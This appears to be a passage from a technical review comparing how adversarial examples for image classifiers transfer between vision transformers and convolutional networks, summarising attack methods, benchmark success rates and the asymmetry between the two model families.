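For ViT-B, d is 25, so the random multipliers range from −24 to 26. A typical attention weight among 197 tokens is only about 0.005, so multiplying it gives a number between −0.12 and 0.13, and the softmax turns a row of such numbers into almost equal weights. The altered blocks therefore probably mix most tokens nearly evenly, with some noise, and only the largest attention weights stand out. The second part of the method adds a fraction of each block's output from earlier steps to its current output, much as momentum does with gradients.

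Together, the two changes raised the transfer rate from ViT-B to ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, from 38.2% to 68.3%. Ren and colleagues also compared scrambling with PNA in the same five blocks. The average transfer rate over all targets was 50.9% with momentum alone, 60.6% with PNA and 80.3% with scrambling. Most of scrambling's improvement must therefore come from something other than blocking the attention gradient. They chose the settings separately for each source model, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

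*Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its attack on the observation that a transformer keeps working when parts of it are missing. The attack randomly drops attention weights, swaps attention maps between heads, inserts tokens from the unaltered image, and averages several randomly thinned copies of the fully connected layers. As it runs, it learns which of these operations to use in each block. The transfer rate from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 was 77.7%, compared with 39.4% for a momentum attack.

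They also append extra tokens to the input and train those tokens to make the source model resist the attack, which gives some of the benefit of adversarial training without retraining the network. The momentum attack's average success rate rose from 54.1% to 68.3% with 400 of these tokens, but fell slightly with only one.

PGN, an attack that can use any source model, achieved much of the overall improvement without these techniques. In the same experiment, its success rate from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 was 68.9%, about three quarters of the way from the momentum attack's rate to the new method's.

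*ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines four transformer-based sources: ViT-B/16, PiT-B, a DeiT and Visformer-S. It makes three altered versions of each: one with attention heads randomly dropped, one with attention scores randomly rescaled and one with shuffled features mixed into the fully connected layers. It then attacks all the versions at once. An automated search sets the amount of randomness by testing how well each altered model's examples fool the other three sources. The search uses separate images and no target models, so the attack is not tuned to the test. The method also gives more weight to sources with a low loss, which the combined attack otherwise tends to neglect. On convolutional targets, it beat the best earlier ensemble attack by 15.3 points on average. This figure is not comparable with the single-source rates above because four models contributed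 to each example.

### Whether the gap between families closes

A better attack on a transformer can raise the transfer rate to convolutional networks without narrowing the gap between that rate and the rate to other transformers. In the simple sum used earlier, increasing source strength raises the rate by the same amount on every target. The gap shrinks only if the attack raises the rate more on convolutional networks than on transformers.

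Ming and colleagues tested four sources on the same targets, so their results can be used to check this. The table gives average transfer rates in percent, excluding attacks on the source itself and attacks that used their optional patch-dropping step.

| Source | Momentum: transformers | Momentum: convolutional | Token tuning: transformers | Token tuning: convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.9 | 29.0 | 77.4 | 49.8 |
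| PiT-B | 36.7 | 32.0 | 85.9 | 75.3 |
| CaiT-S/24 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 91.2 | 68.2 |
| Visformer-S | 42.5 | 40.8 | 67.0 | 77.1 |

The average gap stayed at 13 points under the stronger attack. The gap grew for ViT-B/16 and PiT-B and narrowed slightly for CaiT-S/24, a deeper transformer. It reversed for Visformer-S, whose examples fooled convolutional networks more often than transformers. Visformer combines convolutional layers with attention, so the stronger attack may have brought out features the model shares with convolutional networks.

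In the results from Naseer and colleagues, refinement narrowed the gap between convolutional and transformer targets, mostly because the rate on transformers was already closer to 100% and had less room to rise. With momentum, refinement raised DeiT-B's average rate on four convolutional targets from 45.4% to 71.2%, and on five transformers from 65.4% to 85.4%, so the gap fell from 20 points to 14. But it removed 47% of the failures on convolutional targets and 58% of those on transformers, so by that measure it helped more among transformers. With input diversity, the gap fell from 9 points to under 4, though refinement removed similar shares of the failures, 63% on convolutional targets and 64% on transformers.

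In other experiments, there was almost no gap between transformers and convolutional networks as targets. Ren and colleagues found that momentum attacks made on ViT-B fooled transformers 51.6% of the time on average and convolutional networks 50.2%. Their full method raised these rates to 84.7% and 83.8%. Zhang and colleagues had found a gap of 21 points with the same kind of source and attack. The choice of targets probably explains much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues used Inception networks and a ResNet with 152 layers, while Ren and colleagues used mostly small networks such as ResNet-18 and MobileNet-v3.

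Mistakes the models make without any attack may also have hidden part of the gap. Ren and colleagues describe their 1,000 images as randomly selected. ResNet-18 misclassifies about 30% of ImageNet's validation images with no attack. If the sample was not filtered to remove such images, ResNet-18's reported rate of 51.7% would fall to about 31% when counting only images it classified correctly before the attack. The transformers are more accurate, so their rates would fall less.

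Across these papers, the new attacks improve transfer to convolutional networks and to transformers by roughly similar amounts. COGO, the frequency-based attack from Gao and colleagues, also helped about equally on both families. One would expect this if the new attacks mainly stop the perturbation from overfitting to one transformer. They make transformers much better sources of adversarial examples but do little to remove whatever separates the two families.

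### What happens to the asymmetry

Strengthening only the attack on the transformer almost automatically widens the asymmetry, because it raises one of the two rates and not the other. In the tests by Naseer and colleagues, with the plain momentum attack, DeiT-B's average rate on convolutional networks was 18 points above VGG19's average rate on transformers. Adding self-ensemble and refinement to the attack on DeiT-B alone increases the gap to 44 points. The additional 26 points reflect the stronger attack on DeiT-B rather than a new difference between the architectures.

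A fairer test uses the same attack in both directions. Liu and colleagues ran several general attacks from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50, and the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes the same attacks from ResNet-50 to a vision transformer. Both used a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The three variants below build on MI-FGSM. NI-FGSM computes the gradient a little further along the current direction, VMI-FGSM corrects the gradient using gradients from nearby images, and EMI-FGSM averages gradients along the previous direction. Rates are in percent, and differences are in percentage points.

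| Attack | Transformer to ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 to transformer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 39.4 | 14.5 | 24.9 |
| NI-FGSM | 40.3 | 15.4 | 24.9 |
| VMI-FGSM | 50.3 | 31.9 | 18.4 |
| EMI-FGSM | 57.7 | 25.2 | 32.5 |

The asymmetry appears with all four attacks, but it grows with one and shrinks with another, so stronger attacks do not generally favour transformers as sources. The differences are probably overstated, because the two papers used different images, and those in the left column seem to include some that the models misclassified without any attack. Liu and colleagues report that MI-FGSM on ViT-B/16 fooled Inception-v3 42.2% of the time, compared with 31.7% on Zhang and colleagues' filtered images.

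*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* tests transfer in both directions, which avoids comparing results from different papers. It includes a strengthened attack called MuMoDIG, which had a 71.3% success rate from ViT-B/16 to Inception-v3. This attack, too, did significantly worse in the opposite direction.

Researchers have rarely adapted transformer-specific attacks to convolutional source models. Naseer and colleagues refined the intermediate features of ResNet-50 and found that transfer improved, but by much less than for DeiT-S, which is of similar size. The method suits a ResNet poorly because the network's four stages produce features of different lengths, so the final classifier cannot take the earlier ones as input without new trained layers. Zhang and colleagues had more success when they applied TGR to ResNet-v2-152. The transfer rate to Inception-ResNet-v2 rose from 50.8% to 67.6%, a larger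 gain than TGR produced from ViT-B/16 to any convolutional network. However, they tested those examples only on other convolutional networks and did not measure transfer to vision transformers, which matters most for the asymmetry.

Results from attacks developed for convolutional sources suggest that this rate can rise substantially. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the best general gradient-only attack made on ResNet-50 fooled the transformer 46.3% of the time, and *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports 71.3% from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16. That is about 6 percentage points below the 77.7% that Liu and colleagues reached in the opposite direction, although the two experiments differ in more than the direction of transfer.

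## Stronger attacks made on convolutional networks

Plain attacks made on convolutional networks rarely fool vision transformers, but stronger attacks fool them far more often. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, examples made on ResNet-50 with momentum alone fooled a vision transformer 14.5% of the time, and the best attack fooled it 90.6% of the time. Most of these attacks also work on transformer sources, so it's unclear from these rates how the asymmetry changes.

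### Why averaging over altered images helps

Many of the strongest attacks compute the gradient on altered copies of the image. Input diversity, which randomly resizes and pads the image, is an early example. If T is the alteration and f is the source model, the attack follows

$$\nabla_x J(f(T(x)),y)=\left(\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_u J(f(u),y)\Big|_{u=T(x)}$$

The attack computes the gradient for the altered image and uses the chain rule to carry it back to the original pixels. At the next step, a response to the outline of a dog's ear will again produce a gradient on the ear, whereas a response that depends on one exact alignment of pixels will produce a gradient elsewhere or disappear.

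To see what averaging can and cannot remove, write the gradient from copy i as c + n_i, where c also works against other models and n_i is peculiar to the source. Suppose each component of n_i has variance σ² and correlation ρ between copies. After averaging N copies, the variance of the peculiar part is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

When ρ = 0, averaging over twenty copies cuts the variance to a twentieth. The first term, however, does not shrink as the attack uses more copies. If a network responds in the same peculiar way to every copy, averaging preserves that response, including any responses that convolutional networks share and transformers lack. Averaging should therefore reduce dependence on one source model, but it is not guaranteed to help the attack transfer across families.

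Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), who are not the Liu and colleagues who exploited redundancy in transformers, describe such attacks as implicit ensembles in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. Attacking N altered copies of an image resembles attacking N models that share the same weights.

Variance tuning averages over small random changes instead of resizing. It measures how the average gradient near the image differs from the gradient at the image itself:

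$$V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\nabla J(x')\right]-\nabla J(x)$$

The attack adds V to the ordinary gradient. In Wang and colleagues' version, the two ∇J(x) terms cancel, leaving the average gradient over the neighbourhood. A narrow peak in the loss, which may exist only in the source model, has little influence on that average.

### The February 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran the attacks under the same settings rather than taking success rates from the original papers, which often used different images and weak baselines. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with the usual ten steps and budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates in percent. The convolutional targets are VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3.

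| Attack on ResNet-50 | Three convolutional targets | ViT | PiT, Visformer and Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 29.3 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| Momentum | 49.6 | 14.5 | 25.6 |
| Input diversity | 64.8 | 27.5 | 44.8 |
| Variance tuning | 65.0 | 31.9 | 51.7 |
| Block shuffle and rotation | 94.4 | 54.3 | 84.6 |
| Deformation-constrained warping | 96.9 | 59.8 | 74.0 |
| MEF | 93.6 | 68.4 | 85.9 |
| OPS | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.2 |

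MEF searches for regions where the loss stays high even at the worst nearby point. OPS combines many image transformations with random perturbations. All the attacks below the first row build on momentum or include it.

Input diversity and variance tuning raised the success rate on ViT by 13 and 17 points, and the rate on convolutional networks by about 15, so the averaging they do evidently helps beyond the source's own family. The gap between the convolutional targets and ViT still stayed between 33 and 40 points for the attacks from momentum to warping. It narrowed to 25 points with MEF and 8 with OPS, when the rate on convolutional networks had almost no room left to rise.

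Some attacks that change only how the gradient is computed do much better than variance tuning. PGN fooled ViT 50.1% of the time and MEF 68.4%.

The rates include clean errors. I-FGSM's 7.5% is a rough upper limit on ViT's clean error. Clean errors could therefore account for up to about half of the momentum attack's 14.5%, but they would hardly affect the rates at the bottom of the table.

The choice of targets affects averages more. Visformer, a hybrid, sometimes behaves almost exactly like a convolutional network. LTP, which trains a separate network to generate perturbations, fooled the three convolutional targets 99.0% of the time, Visformer 98.4%, and ViT only 53.5%. An average over transformers that includes hybrids can therefore be high even when plain transformers such as ViT are fooled much less often.

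When Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together with a standard ensemble attack, the success rate on ViT was 32.2%, about the same as the 31.9% that variance tuning achieved with ResNet-50 alone. The four networks may share many of the responses that fail to transfer, in which case combining them would not remove those responses.

OPS probably reached 90.6% partly because it uses a lot of computation. When Liu and colleagues limited every attack to 21 altered copies per step, OPS succeeded 58.3% of the time from ResNet-18 to ViT-B/16 and 72.9% from ResNet-101. They used different source models, so the comparison with the 90.6% result is loose, but they found that success generally rose as they increased the number of copies from 10 to 101. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend that papers report how much computation their attacks use.

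They also recommend the newer published ResNet weights, which were trained with stronger augmentation. Using these weights would make the benchmark more current, but it would also change the source model, and adversarial examples made on a slightly more robust ResNet-50 can transfer much better to ViT even with the same attack.

### Testing beyond convolutional targets

For years, researchers tested new transfer attacks mostly on convolutional networks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) repeated 12 attacks on 18 targets to measure how much this had inflated the results. The targets were four convolutional networks, seven transformers, four spiking networks (whose units send discrete pulses) and three dynamic networks (which can stop early or examine only part of an image). The spiking and dynamic networks were all built from convolutional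 ones.

Yu and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet images that all seven source models classified correctly. They ran PGD for 40 steps with a budget of 16/255, then counted how many of the images that fooled the source also fooled each target. The table gives the average rates in percent with ResNet-50 as the source, excluding attacks on ResNet-50 itself.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Three convolutional targets | Seven transformer targets |
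|---|---|---|
| PGD | 34.0 | 3.4 |
| Momentum | 52.2 | 8.1 |
| Input diversity | 68.4 | 9.5 |
| Skip gradient method | 70.8 | 16.3 |
| Linear backpropagation | 80.0 | 11.4 |

The last two attacks change how the gradient flows back through the network. The skip gradient method gives more weight to the shortcuts that carry a ResNet layer's input around it, while linear backpropagation ignores some of the nonlinear steps. The skip gradient method worked better on all seven transformers, but someone who tested only on convolutional networks would choose linear backpropagation.

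The results support the claim that tests on convolutional networks overstate transfer. An 80% success rate on convolutional networks corresponded to 11% outside that family. Yu and colleagues also counted the images that fooled all 18 models. With the best attack made on ResNet-50, 1.2% of images did so, compared with 5.6% for input diversity on ViT-B/16. This score depends heavily on the hardest target. For attacks made on ResNet-50, that was ViT-L/16, which none of them fooled more than 4.8% of the time.

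The two evaluations give different results for variance tuning. In the 2026 benchmark, it more than doubled the momentum attack's success rate from ResNet-50 to ViT, whereas Yu and colleagues found a slight fall on ViT-B/16, from 6.2% to 5.3%. This may be because of the difference in the number of steps or because of the settings for the random neighbourhood. A ranking of attacks from one protocol may not hold under another.

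### Warping and stretching the image

In 2024, Lin, Luo and colleagues designed an attack specifically for transfer between model families (*Boosting Adversarial Transferability across Model Genus by Deformation-Constrained Warping*). They argued that convolutional networks overfit to local patterns, and that resizing or dimming a whole image varies those patterns too little.

Their attack bends the image as if it were printed on a rubber sheet. It places nine control points on the image, moves them by random amounts ξ and shifts the pixels in between smoothly. A random bend can ruin the object, so the attack first adjusts ξ to make the image easier for the source model to classify:

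$$\hat\xi=\xi-\beta\,\nabla_\xi J\big(f(T(x;\xi)),y\big)$$

The attack then computes the gradient that increases the loss on the warped image, averages this gradient over 15 such warps and adds momentum. The perturbation has to work despite warps that favour the correct label, and one that works only at exact pixel positions will usually fail.

Lin and colleagues report accuracy after the attack. The table shows this accuracy converted to average transfer rates, corrected for clean error, for ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 as sources. The spectrum attack, the strongest earlier method they tested, randomly rescales an image's frequencies and also uses 15 copies.

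| Source and attack | Eight transformer-type targets | Four convolutional targets |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, input diversity | 48.5 | 77.6 |
| ResNet-50, spectrum | 69.2 | 90.6 |
| ResNet-50, warping | 76.5 | 93.5 |
| Inception-v3, input diversity | 34.0 | 61.9 |
| Inception-v3, spectrum | 48.1 | 73.8 |
| Inception-v3, warping | 63.7 | 82.8 |

Warping improved on the spectrum attack by more points on transformers than on convolutional networks, but it removed a slightly smaller share of the remaining failures on transformers. With ResNet-50 as the source, it removed 24% on transformers and 31% on convolutional networks. With Inception-v3, it removed 30% and 34%. Warping therefore seems to be a better attack in general, and the evidence that it specifically overcomes the difference between families is weak. Its advantage over the spectrum attack also requires extra computation, because it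 needs an additional gradient for each warp.

The hybrids again raised the average. The corrected rate from ResNet-50 was 57.3% on ViT-B/16, but 85.3% on LeViT-256 and 88.4% on Visformer-S.

Liu and colleagues use simpler distortions in their attack, FRO. It cuts the image at two random places along each side, stretches some of the resulting strips and shrinks others, keeping the total size the same, and then tilts the whole image in perspective. Stretching changes what a convolutional filter covers and what falls inside a transformer's patch, so Liu and colleagues expected it to produce useful variation for both families.

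They also propose a way to measure how differently the families respond to altered images. Let h be the early part of a network. For each altered copy, they record how far the internal response moves from its value on the original image, and then compare every pair of copies:

$$\Delta_i^h=h(T_i(x))-h(x),\qquad R_h[i,j]=\frac{\mathrm{mean}\,(\Delta_i^h-\Delta_j^h)^2}{\tau_h}$$

Dividing by τ_h, the average squared movement, puts the networks on a common scale. The response gap is the average difference between the two tables of comparisons:

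$$\mathrm{Gap}=\mathrm{mean}_{i\ne j}\,\big|R_{\mathrm{CNN}}[i,j]-R_{\mathrm{ViT}}[i,j]\big|$$

If stretched and tilted copies of an image produce similar responses in ResNet-18 but very different ones in ViT-B/16, that pair increases the gap between the models. Comparing copies within each model avoids directly comparing features of different shapes and sizes.

Liu and colleagues conclude that FRO reduces the response gap, although the attack never minimizes the gap directly. They don't treat a small gap as sufficient for transfer, because the copies must also produce varied gradients. Like a mismatch in frequency, the gap could help explain poor transfer between families but not, by itself, the asymmetry, because its value stays the same when the source and target are swapped.

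With 21 copies per step, FRO examples made on ResNet-18 fooled ViT-B/16 69.1% of the time, 7 percentage points more than the best competing attack. Those made on ResNet-101 fooled it 71.6% of the time, just below the rate for OPS. Liu and colleagues chose FRO's settings by testing ResNet-18 examples on convolutional and transformer targets, which may have favoured FRO in their main comparison.

### Searching a generative model's latent space

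*Latent Transfer Attack*, from March 2026, reports some of the highest success rates on transformers, but it does not keep to the usual perturbation budget. The attack uses the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. An encoder compresses the photograph into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent code, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. The attack changes the code z and leaves the encoder and decoder fixed:

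$$\min_z\; -\mathbb{E}_t\big[J(f(t(\mathrm{Dec}(z))),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{mean}\big[\max(0,|\mathrm{Dec}(z)-x|-\epsilon)\big]$$

The first term raises the source model's loss on the image after a random resize and crop, denoted t. The second penalizes pixel changes larger than ε. The attack runs for 150 steps, averages over four random transformations at each step, and smooths the change in the latent code every tenth step. Because the decoder learned to produce natural-looking images, the attack tends to alter broad, coherent areas of the image instead of adding fine noise.

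With ResNet-50 as the source, the latent attack succeeded 86.5% of the time on average against ViT-B/16, PiT-B, Visformer-S and Swin-T, while the best competing attack averaged 72.8%. The latent attack averaged 90.9% on four convolutional targets, so the gap between the two families was only about 4 points.

Of the four transformer-type targets, only ViT-B/16 has the plain design. Visformer is a hybrid, and PiT is too by a strict definition, because it uses convolution to shrink its grid of tokens. Swin is not a hybrid, but its attention is local. The rate was 71.3% on ViT-B/16 and between 91.1% and 92.1% on the other three.

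The budget is a larger problem. An ordinary attack clips every pixel value to the limit, but the latent attack only adds a penalty for exceeding it. The paper's image-quality figures make it possible to check whether the penalty was strong enough. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the root-mean-square pixel change, r, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=20\log_{10}(255/r)$$

If an attack changes no value by more than 16 brightness levels, the root-mean-square change r is at most 16 and PSNR is at least 24.05 dB. The latent attack on ResNet-50 had an average PSNR of 22.26 dB, equivalent to an r of about 20, so it exceeded the 16-level budget on at least some images and probably on most. The pixel attacks in the same comparison had PSNRs between 25.0 and 27.0 dB, equivalent to an r of 11 to 14.

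Some of that change comes from compression. Encoding and decoding an image without attacking it already gives a PSNR of 25.98, or about 13 levels, and causes few errors. But the penalty did little to limit the attack. Changing ε from 4/255 to 32/255 left average success between 89.5% and 89.9%. Removing the penalty gave 90.3%, compared with 89.9% for the full method.

The attacks that succeeded most often also changed the images most. VGG-16's examples fooled ViT-B/16 93.7% of the time, at a PSNR of 18.75 dB, which is a root-mean-square change of about 29 out of 255 pixel levels. With ResNet-50, turning off the smoothing step raised average success from 89.9% to 98.2% and reduced PSNR from 22.26 to 19.76 dB.

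People may not notice all of this extra change, because it is smoother. In a small study, eight participants judged 19.0% of the latent attack's images to be originals, compared with 19.2% and 11.5% for two pixel attacks and 91.5% for real originals. The attack's score on LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference, was 0.23, within the pixel attacks' range of 0.23 to 0.32. The images look about as altered as those from pixel attacks, but they don't stay within the same limit of 16/255, so the 71.3% on ViT-B/16 isn't comparable with the rates other attacks achieved within it.

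The attack also took 38 seconds per image, while most of the pixel attacks took less than five. All three of its source models were convolutional, so its results don't measure the asymmetry.

### The same attack in both directions

Yu and colleagues ran several attacks in both directions between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Both models classified every unaltered image correctly, so errors on unaltered images cannot affect the result.

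*Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, published by Ma, Li and colleagues in 2023, reports a broader comparison. They generated adversarial examples on three convolutional networks and three sizes of DeiT, then tested them on three other convolutional networks and five other transformers. They ran the attacks for 25 steps on 5,000 images that all six source models classified correctly. They didn't test any pair of models in both directions, so only the family averages are comparable.

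Their own attack is momentum integrated gradients, which Awad and colleagues later used. With b as the baseline image, usually black, and x as the current image, the averaged gradient is

$$IG_i=(x_i-b_i)\,\frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s}\frac{\partial f\big(b+\tfrac{k}{s}(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here s is 20, so each step uses 20 gradients. Ma and colleagues attribute the attack's success partly to implementation invariance, which means that two networks with identical outputs for every input have identical integrated gradients, even if their internal designs differ. But ordinary gradients are also implementation invariant, so this property cannot explain the improvement.

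A simpler explanation is that the method averages over dimmed copies of the image. With a black baseline, the factor x_i − b_i is never negative, so it cannot reverse the sign of a single step. The benchmark supports this explanation. From ResNet-50 to ViT, integrated gradients scored 24.8% and an older attack that averages over scaled copies scored 24.5%. The two were also within about a percentage point of each other on every other target.

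Liu and colleagues also test six newer attacks between ViT-B/16 and each of three convolutional networks: ResNet-18, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. The table combines results from the three studies, which all use a budget of 16/255. The first two columns of figures give rates in percent, averaged where there are several models.

| Models and attack | Convolutional to transformer | Transformer to convolutional | Difference in points | Odds ratio |
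|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16** | | | | |
| PGD (plain) | 2.3 | 10.2 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Momentum (plain) | 6.2 | 21.6 | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Gradient blurring | 3.6 | 10.4 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Variance tuning | 5.3 | 14.8 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| Input diversity | 7.1 | 36.7 | 29.5 | 7.6 |
| **Family averages** | | | | |
| PGD (plain) | 11.8 | 24.9 | 13.2 | 2.5 |
| Momentum (plain) | 26.3 | 50.9 | 24.6 | 2.9 |
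| Integrated gradients | 56.9 | 76.3 | 19.4 | 2.4 |
| **Three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16** | | | | |
| SIA | 49.4 | 81.1 | 31.7 | 4.4 |
| Warping | 51.0 | 80.9 | 29.8 | 4.1 |
| SID | 53.3 | 86.1 | 32.7 | 5.4 |
| OPS | 55.1 | 85.0 | 29.9 | 4.6 |
| CWT | 56.9 | 84.4 | 27.5 | 4.1 |
| FRO | 66.7 | 85.8 | 19.1 | 3.0 |

SIA, SID and CWT are other ways of transforming the image before computing the gradient.

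Success rates cannot exceed 100%, and the odds ratio helps to check whether this limit is hiding the asymmetry. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so a rise from 80% to 90% increases the odds more than a rise from 50% to 60%. The ratio is the odds of successful transfer from transformer to convolutional network divided by the odds in the opposite direction, so a value of 1 would mean no asymmetry.

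Transformers were better sources in every row. In the study by Liu and colleagues, ViT-B/16 was also the better source in all 18 individual comparisons with a convolutional network. Stronger attacks sometimes reduced the difference and sometimes increased it, but none eliminated or reversed it. Compared with momentum, input diversity nearly doubled the difference between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Integrated gradients reduced the difference between the family averages by about 5 points relative to momentum, but the odds ratio fell only from 2.9 to 2.4.

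No average in the table exceeds 86.1%, so rates close to the 100% ceiling do not explain these results. The ceiling is a more serious concern in comparisons within a family, where FRO's rate from ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121 was 99.6%.

FRO is the best evidence that a stronger attack can reduce the asymmetry. Its transfer rate from convolutional networks to ViT-B/16 was about 10 points above that of the next-best attack, while its rate in the other direction was typical. It also had the lowest odds ratio of the six attacks. But its developers tuned it on a convolutional source, so it may have had an advantage in that direction. Clean error is unlikely to matter much. If ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 had the clean error rates that Benz and colleagues found on similar images, the difference between them under FRO would be 16.3 points instead of 16.0.

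The pattern also appears in video. Lin and colleagues ran the same attacks in both directions between two convolutional video classifiers and two transformers. A basic iterative attack made on the convolutional models left the transformers with 96.9% accuracy on average, and one made on the transformers left the convolutional models with 91.6%. With warping, these figures fell to 81.1% and 47.3%, so the difference between directions grew from 5 to 34 percentage points.

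The asymmetry reverses in the 2026 benchmark if one compares the best result in each direction, regardless of the attack. OPS examples made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT 90.6% of the time, while the best transformer-specific attack made on ViT fooled ResNet-50 76.8% of the time. But Wang and colleagues did not run OPS on ViT. When Liu and colleagues did, with only 21 copies per step, it fooled ResNet-50 77.9% of the time, already slightly more often than the best transformer-specific attack.

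## Perturbations optimized against both families at once

When an adversarial example fails to transfer, another perturbation within the same budget might still fool both models. An attacker can test this by optimizing a single perturbation with both models' gradients. If this works, the poor transfer shows only that the single-source attack did not find such a perturbation.

Finding a perturbation that fools both models, by any method, shows that they share an adversarial example for that image. A failed search doesn't rule one out, because a better attack might succeed.

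A short calculation shows why joint attacks should often succeed. As in the earlier calculation about spatial frequency, let θ be the angle between the two models' loss gradients, and assume that both losses are roughly linear. If the gradients are equally long, moving the image a distance ρ midway between them raises both losses in proportion to

$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}}$$

If the two models' gradients are unrelated, the angle θ between them is 90°. The single-source attack then has no effect on the target, while the joint attack has 71% of the maximum effect on both models. Some direction works against both models unless their gradients are exactly opposite.

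A perturbation optimized against both families that fools both is only weak evidence that they share a weakness, because it can combine two unrelated attacks. The usual perturbation budget is large enough for both attacks, since a direct attack on either family needs only a small part of it. Testing the perturbation on models that the attacker did not optimize against gives better evidence of shared weaknesses.

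### The self-attention gradient attack

Mahmood and colleagues built a joint attack called the self-attention gradient attack (SAGA). At each step it follows the sign of a weighted sum of gradients:

$$G=\sum_{k\in K}\alpha_k\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial x}+\sum_{v\in V}\alpha_v\,\phi_v\odot\frac{\partial L_v}{\partial x}$$

K is the set of convolutional networks, V is the set of transformers, L is each model's loss, and the attacker chooses the weights α. The map φ scales the transformer's gradient at each pixel:

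$$\phi_v=\Big(\prod_{l}\Big[\sum_{h}\big(0.5\,W_{l,h}+0.5\,I\big)\Big]\Big)\odot x$$

W holds the attention weights of head h in layer l. The identity matrix I represents the skip connections, which carry each token past the attention step unchanged. Multiplying the layers' matrices estimates how much each part of the image contributes to the output.

Attention weights and pixel values are never negative, so φ cannot reverse the sign of the transformer's gradient. It only affects which model's gradient determines the sign at pixels where the two disagree, giving the transformer more influence where it attends most. Mahmood and colleagues compared SAGA with a basic attack that used neither the map nor tuned weights, so the comparison does not show how much the map helps.

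The joint attack targeted ViT-L/16 and the largest BiT network available for each dataset, with the same budgets and number of images as in the transfer tests. The reported success rates, averaged over the two models, were 74.0% on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet. This average is the rate an attacker would get if the defender picked one of the two models at random for each image.

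The separate rates for the two models set a minimum for how often one perturbation fooled both, but an average does not show the actual frequency. If a perturbation fools one model on a share a of the images and the other on a share b, it fools both on at least a + b − 1. The table gives this minimum, in percent, for the rates in the paper's supplement.

| Dataset and convolutional network | Transformer fooled | Convolutional network fooled | Both fooled, at least |
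|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BiT | 72.7 | 75.3 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 84.9 | 85.2 | 70.1 |
| CIFAR-100, BiT | 83.3 | 85.5 | 68.8 |
| ImageNet, BiT | 86.7 | 88.0 | 74.7 |

The ImageNet rates average 87.3%, but the main text reports 91.8%, and the paper does not explain the difference. At either rate, a shared perturbation exists for most of the ImageNet images. Attacks on either model alone fooled the other much less often.

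SAGA's success depended heavily on the weights. With equal weights on CIFAR-10, it fooled BiT 99.9% of the time and ViT-L/16 only 5.1%. The best setting gave the transformer a weight of 0.9998 and BiT 0.0002. These weights probably compensate for gradients of very different sizes, because the larger gradient would otherwise determine nearly every sign in the combined gradient. With ResNet-164 in place of BiT, the best weights favoured the convolutional network by 99 to 1. Tuning the weights does not weaken the existence argument, since any perturbation within the budget counts, however it was found.

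### A random choice between two models

Low transfer suggests a defence: keep one model from each family and choose between them at random for every image. Suppose an attack always fools the first model and fools the second with probability t. Its success rate is then

$$\frac{1+t}{2}$$

On ImageNet, Mahmood and colleagues paired the 512-pixel ViT-L/16 with BiT-152. The momentum attack on the transformer succeeded every time, and 26.3% of the resulting examples also fooled BiT-152. Averaging the two rates gives a success rate of 63.15%, so the defence appears to keep 36.85% accuracy even though each model alone keeps none.

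Because transfer is asymmetric, the choice of source model matters. Examples made on BiT-152 fooled the transformer only 13.5% of the time, so an attacker who started from that model would leave the defence with 43.25% accuracy.

But the calculation assumes that the attacker uses only one model's gradient. SAGA uses both models' gradients and reduces accuracy to 8.2% according to the main text, or 12.7% according to the supplement. Most of the apparent robustness disappears once the attacker has both sets of weights.

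### Attackers without the models' weights

Mahmood and colleagues found much larger gains against attackers who could not compute the models' gradients. They tested two such attackers:

- **RayS** could send up to 10,000 altered versions of each image and see only the predicted label. It did not know the architectures, weights or training data.
- **The adaptive attack** had all the CIFAR-10 training images and could ask the defence to label them. It trained its own ViT-B/32 on those labels, starting from a version pretrained on ImageNet-21k like the defenders' models, and then attacked that copy.

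Under RayS, the mixed defence was 66.5 points more accurate than a single model on CIFAR-10, 73 points on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 points on ImageNet. Under the adaptive attack, tested only on CIFAR-10, it kept 57% accuracy, a gain of 26.2 points.

Low transfer cannot explain all of the RayS gain. Against RayS on CIFAR-10, ViT-L/16 alone kept 14.5% accuracy and BiT alone kept 3.7%. If the 66.5-point gain is relative to ViT-L/16, the mixed defence kept about 81%. Even if examples that fooled BiT never fooled the transformer, a random choice between the two would keep only about 52%. The rest of the gain probably comes from the randomness. RayS searches for the point where the label changes, and it can't find that point reliably if the same image gets different labels on different tries.

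An attacker could send each query five times, which would reach both models about 94% of the time. Choosing randomly between two transformers would be a useful control, because it would separate the effect of randomness from the effect of mixing families.

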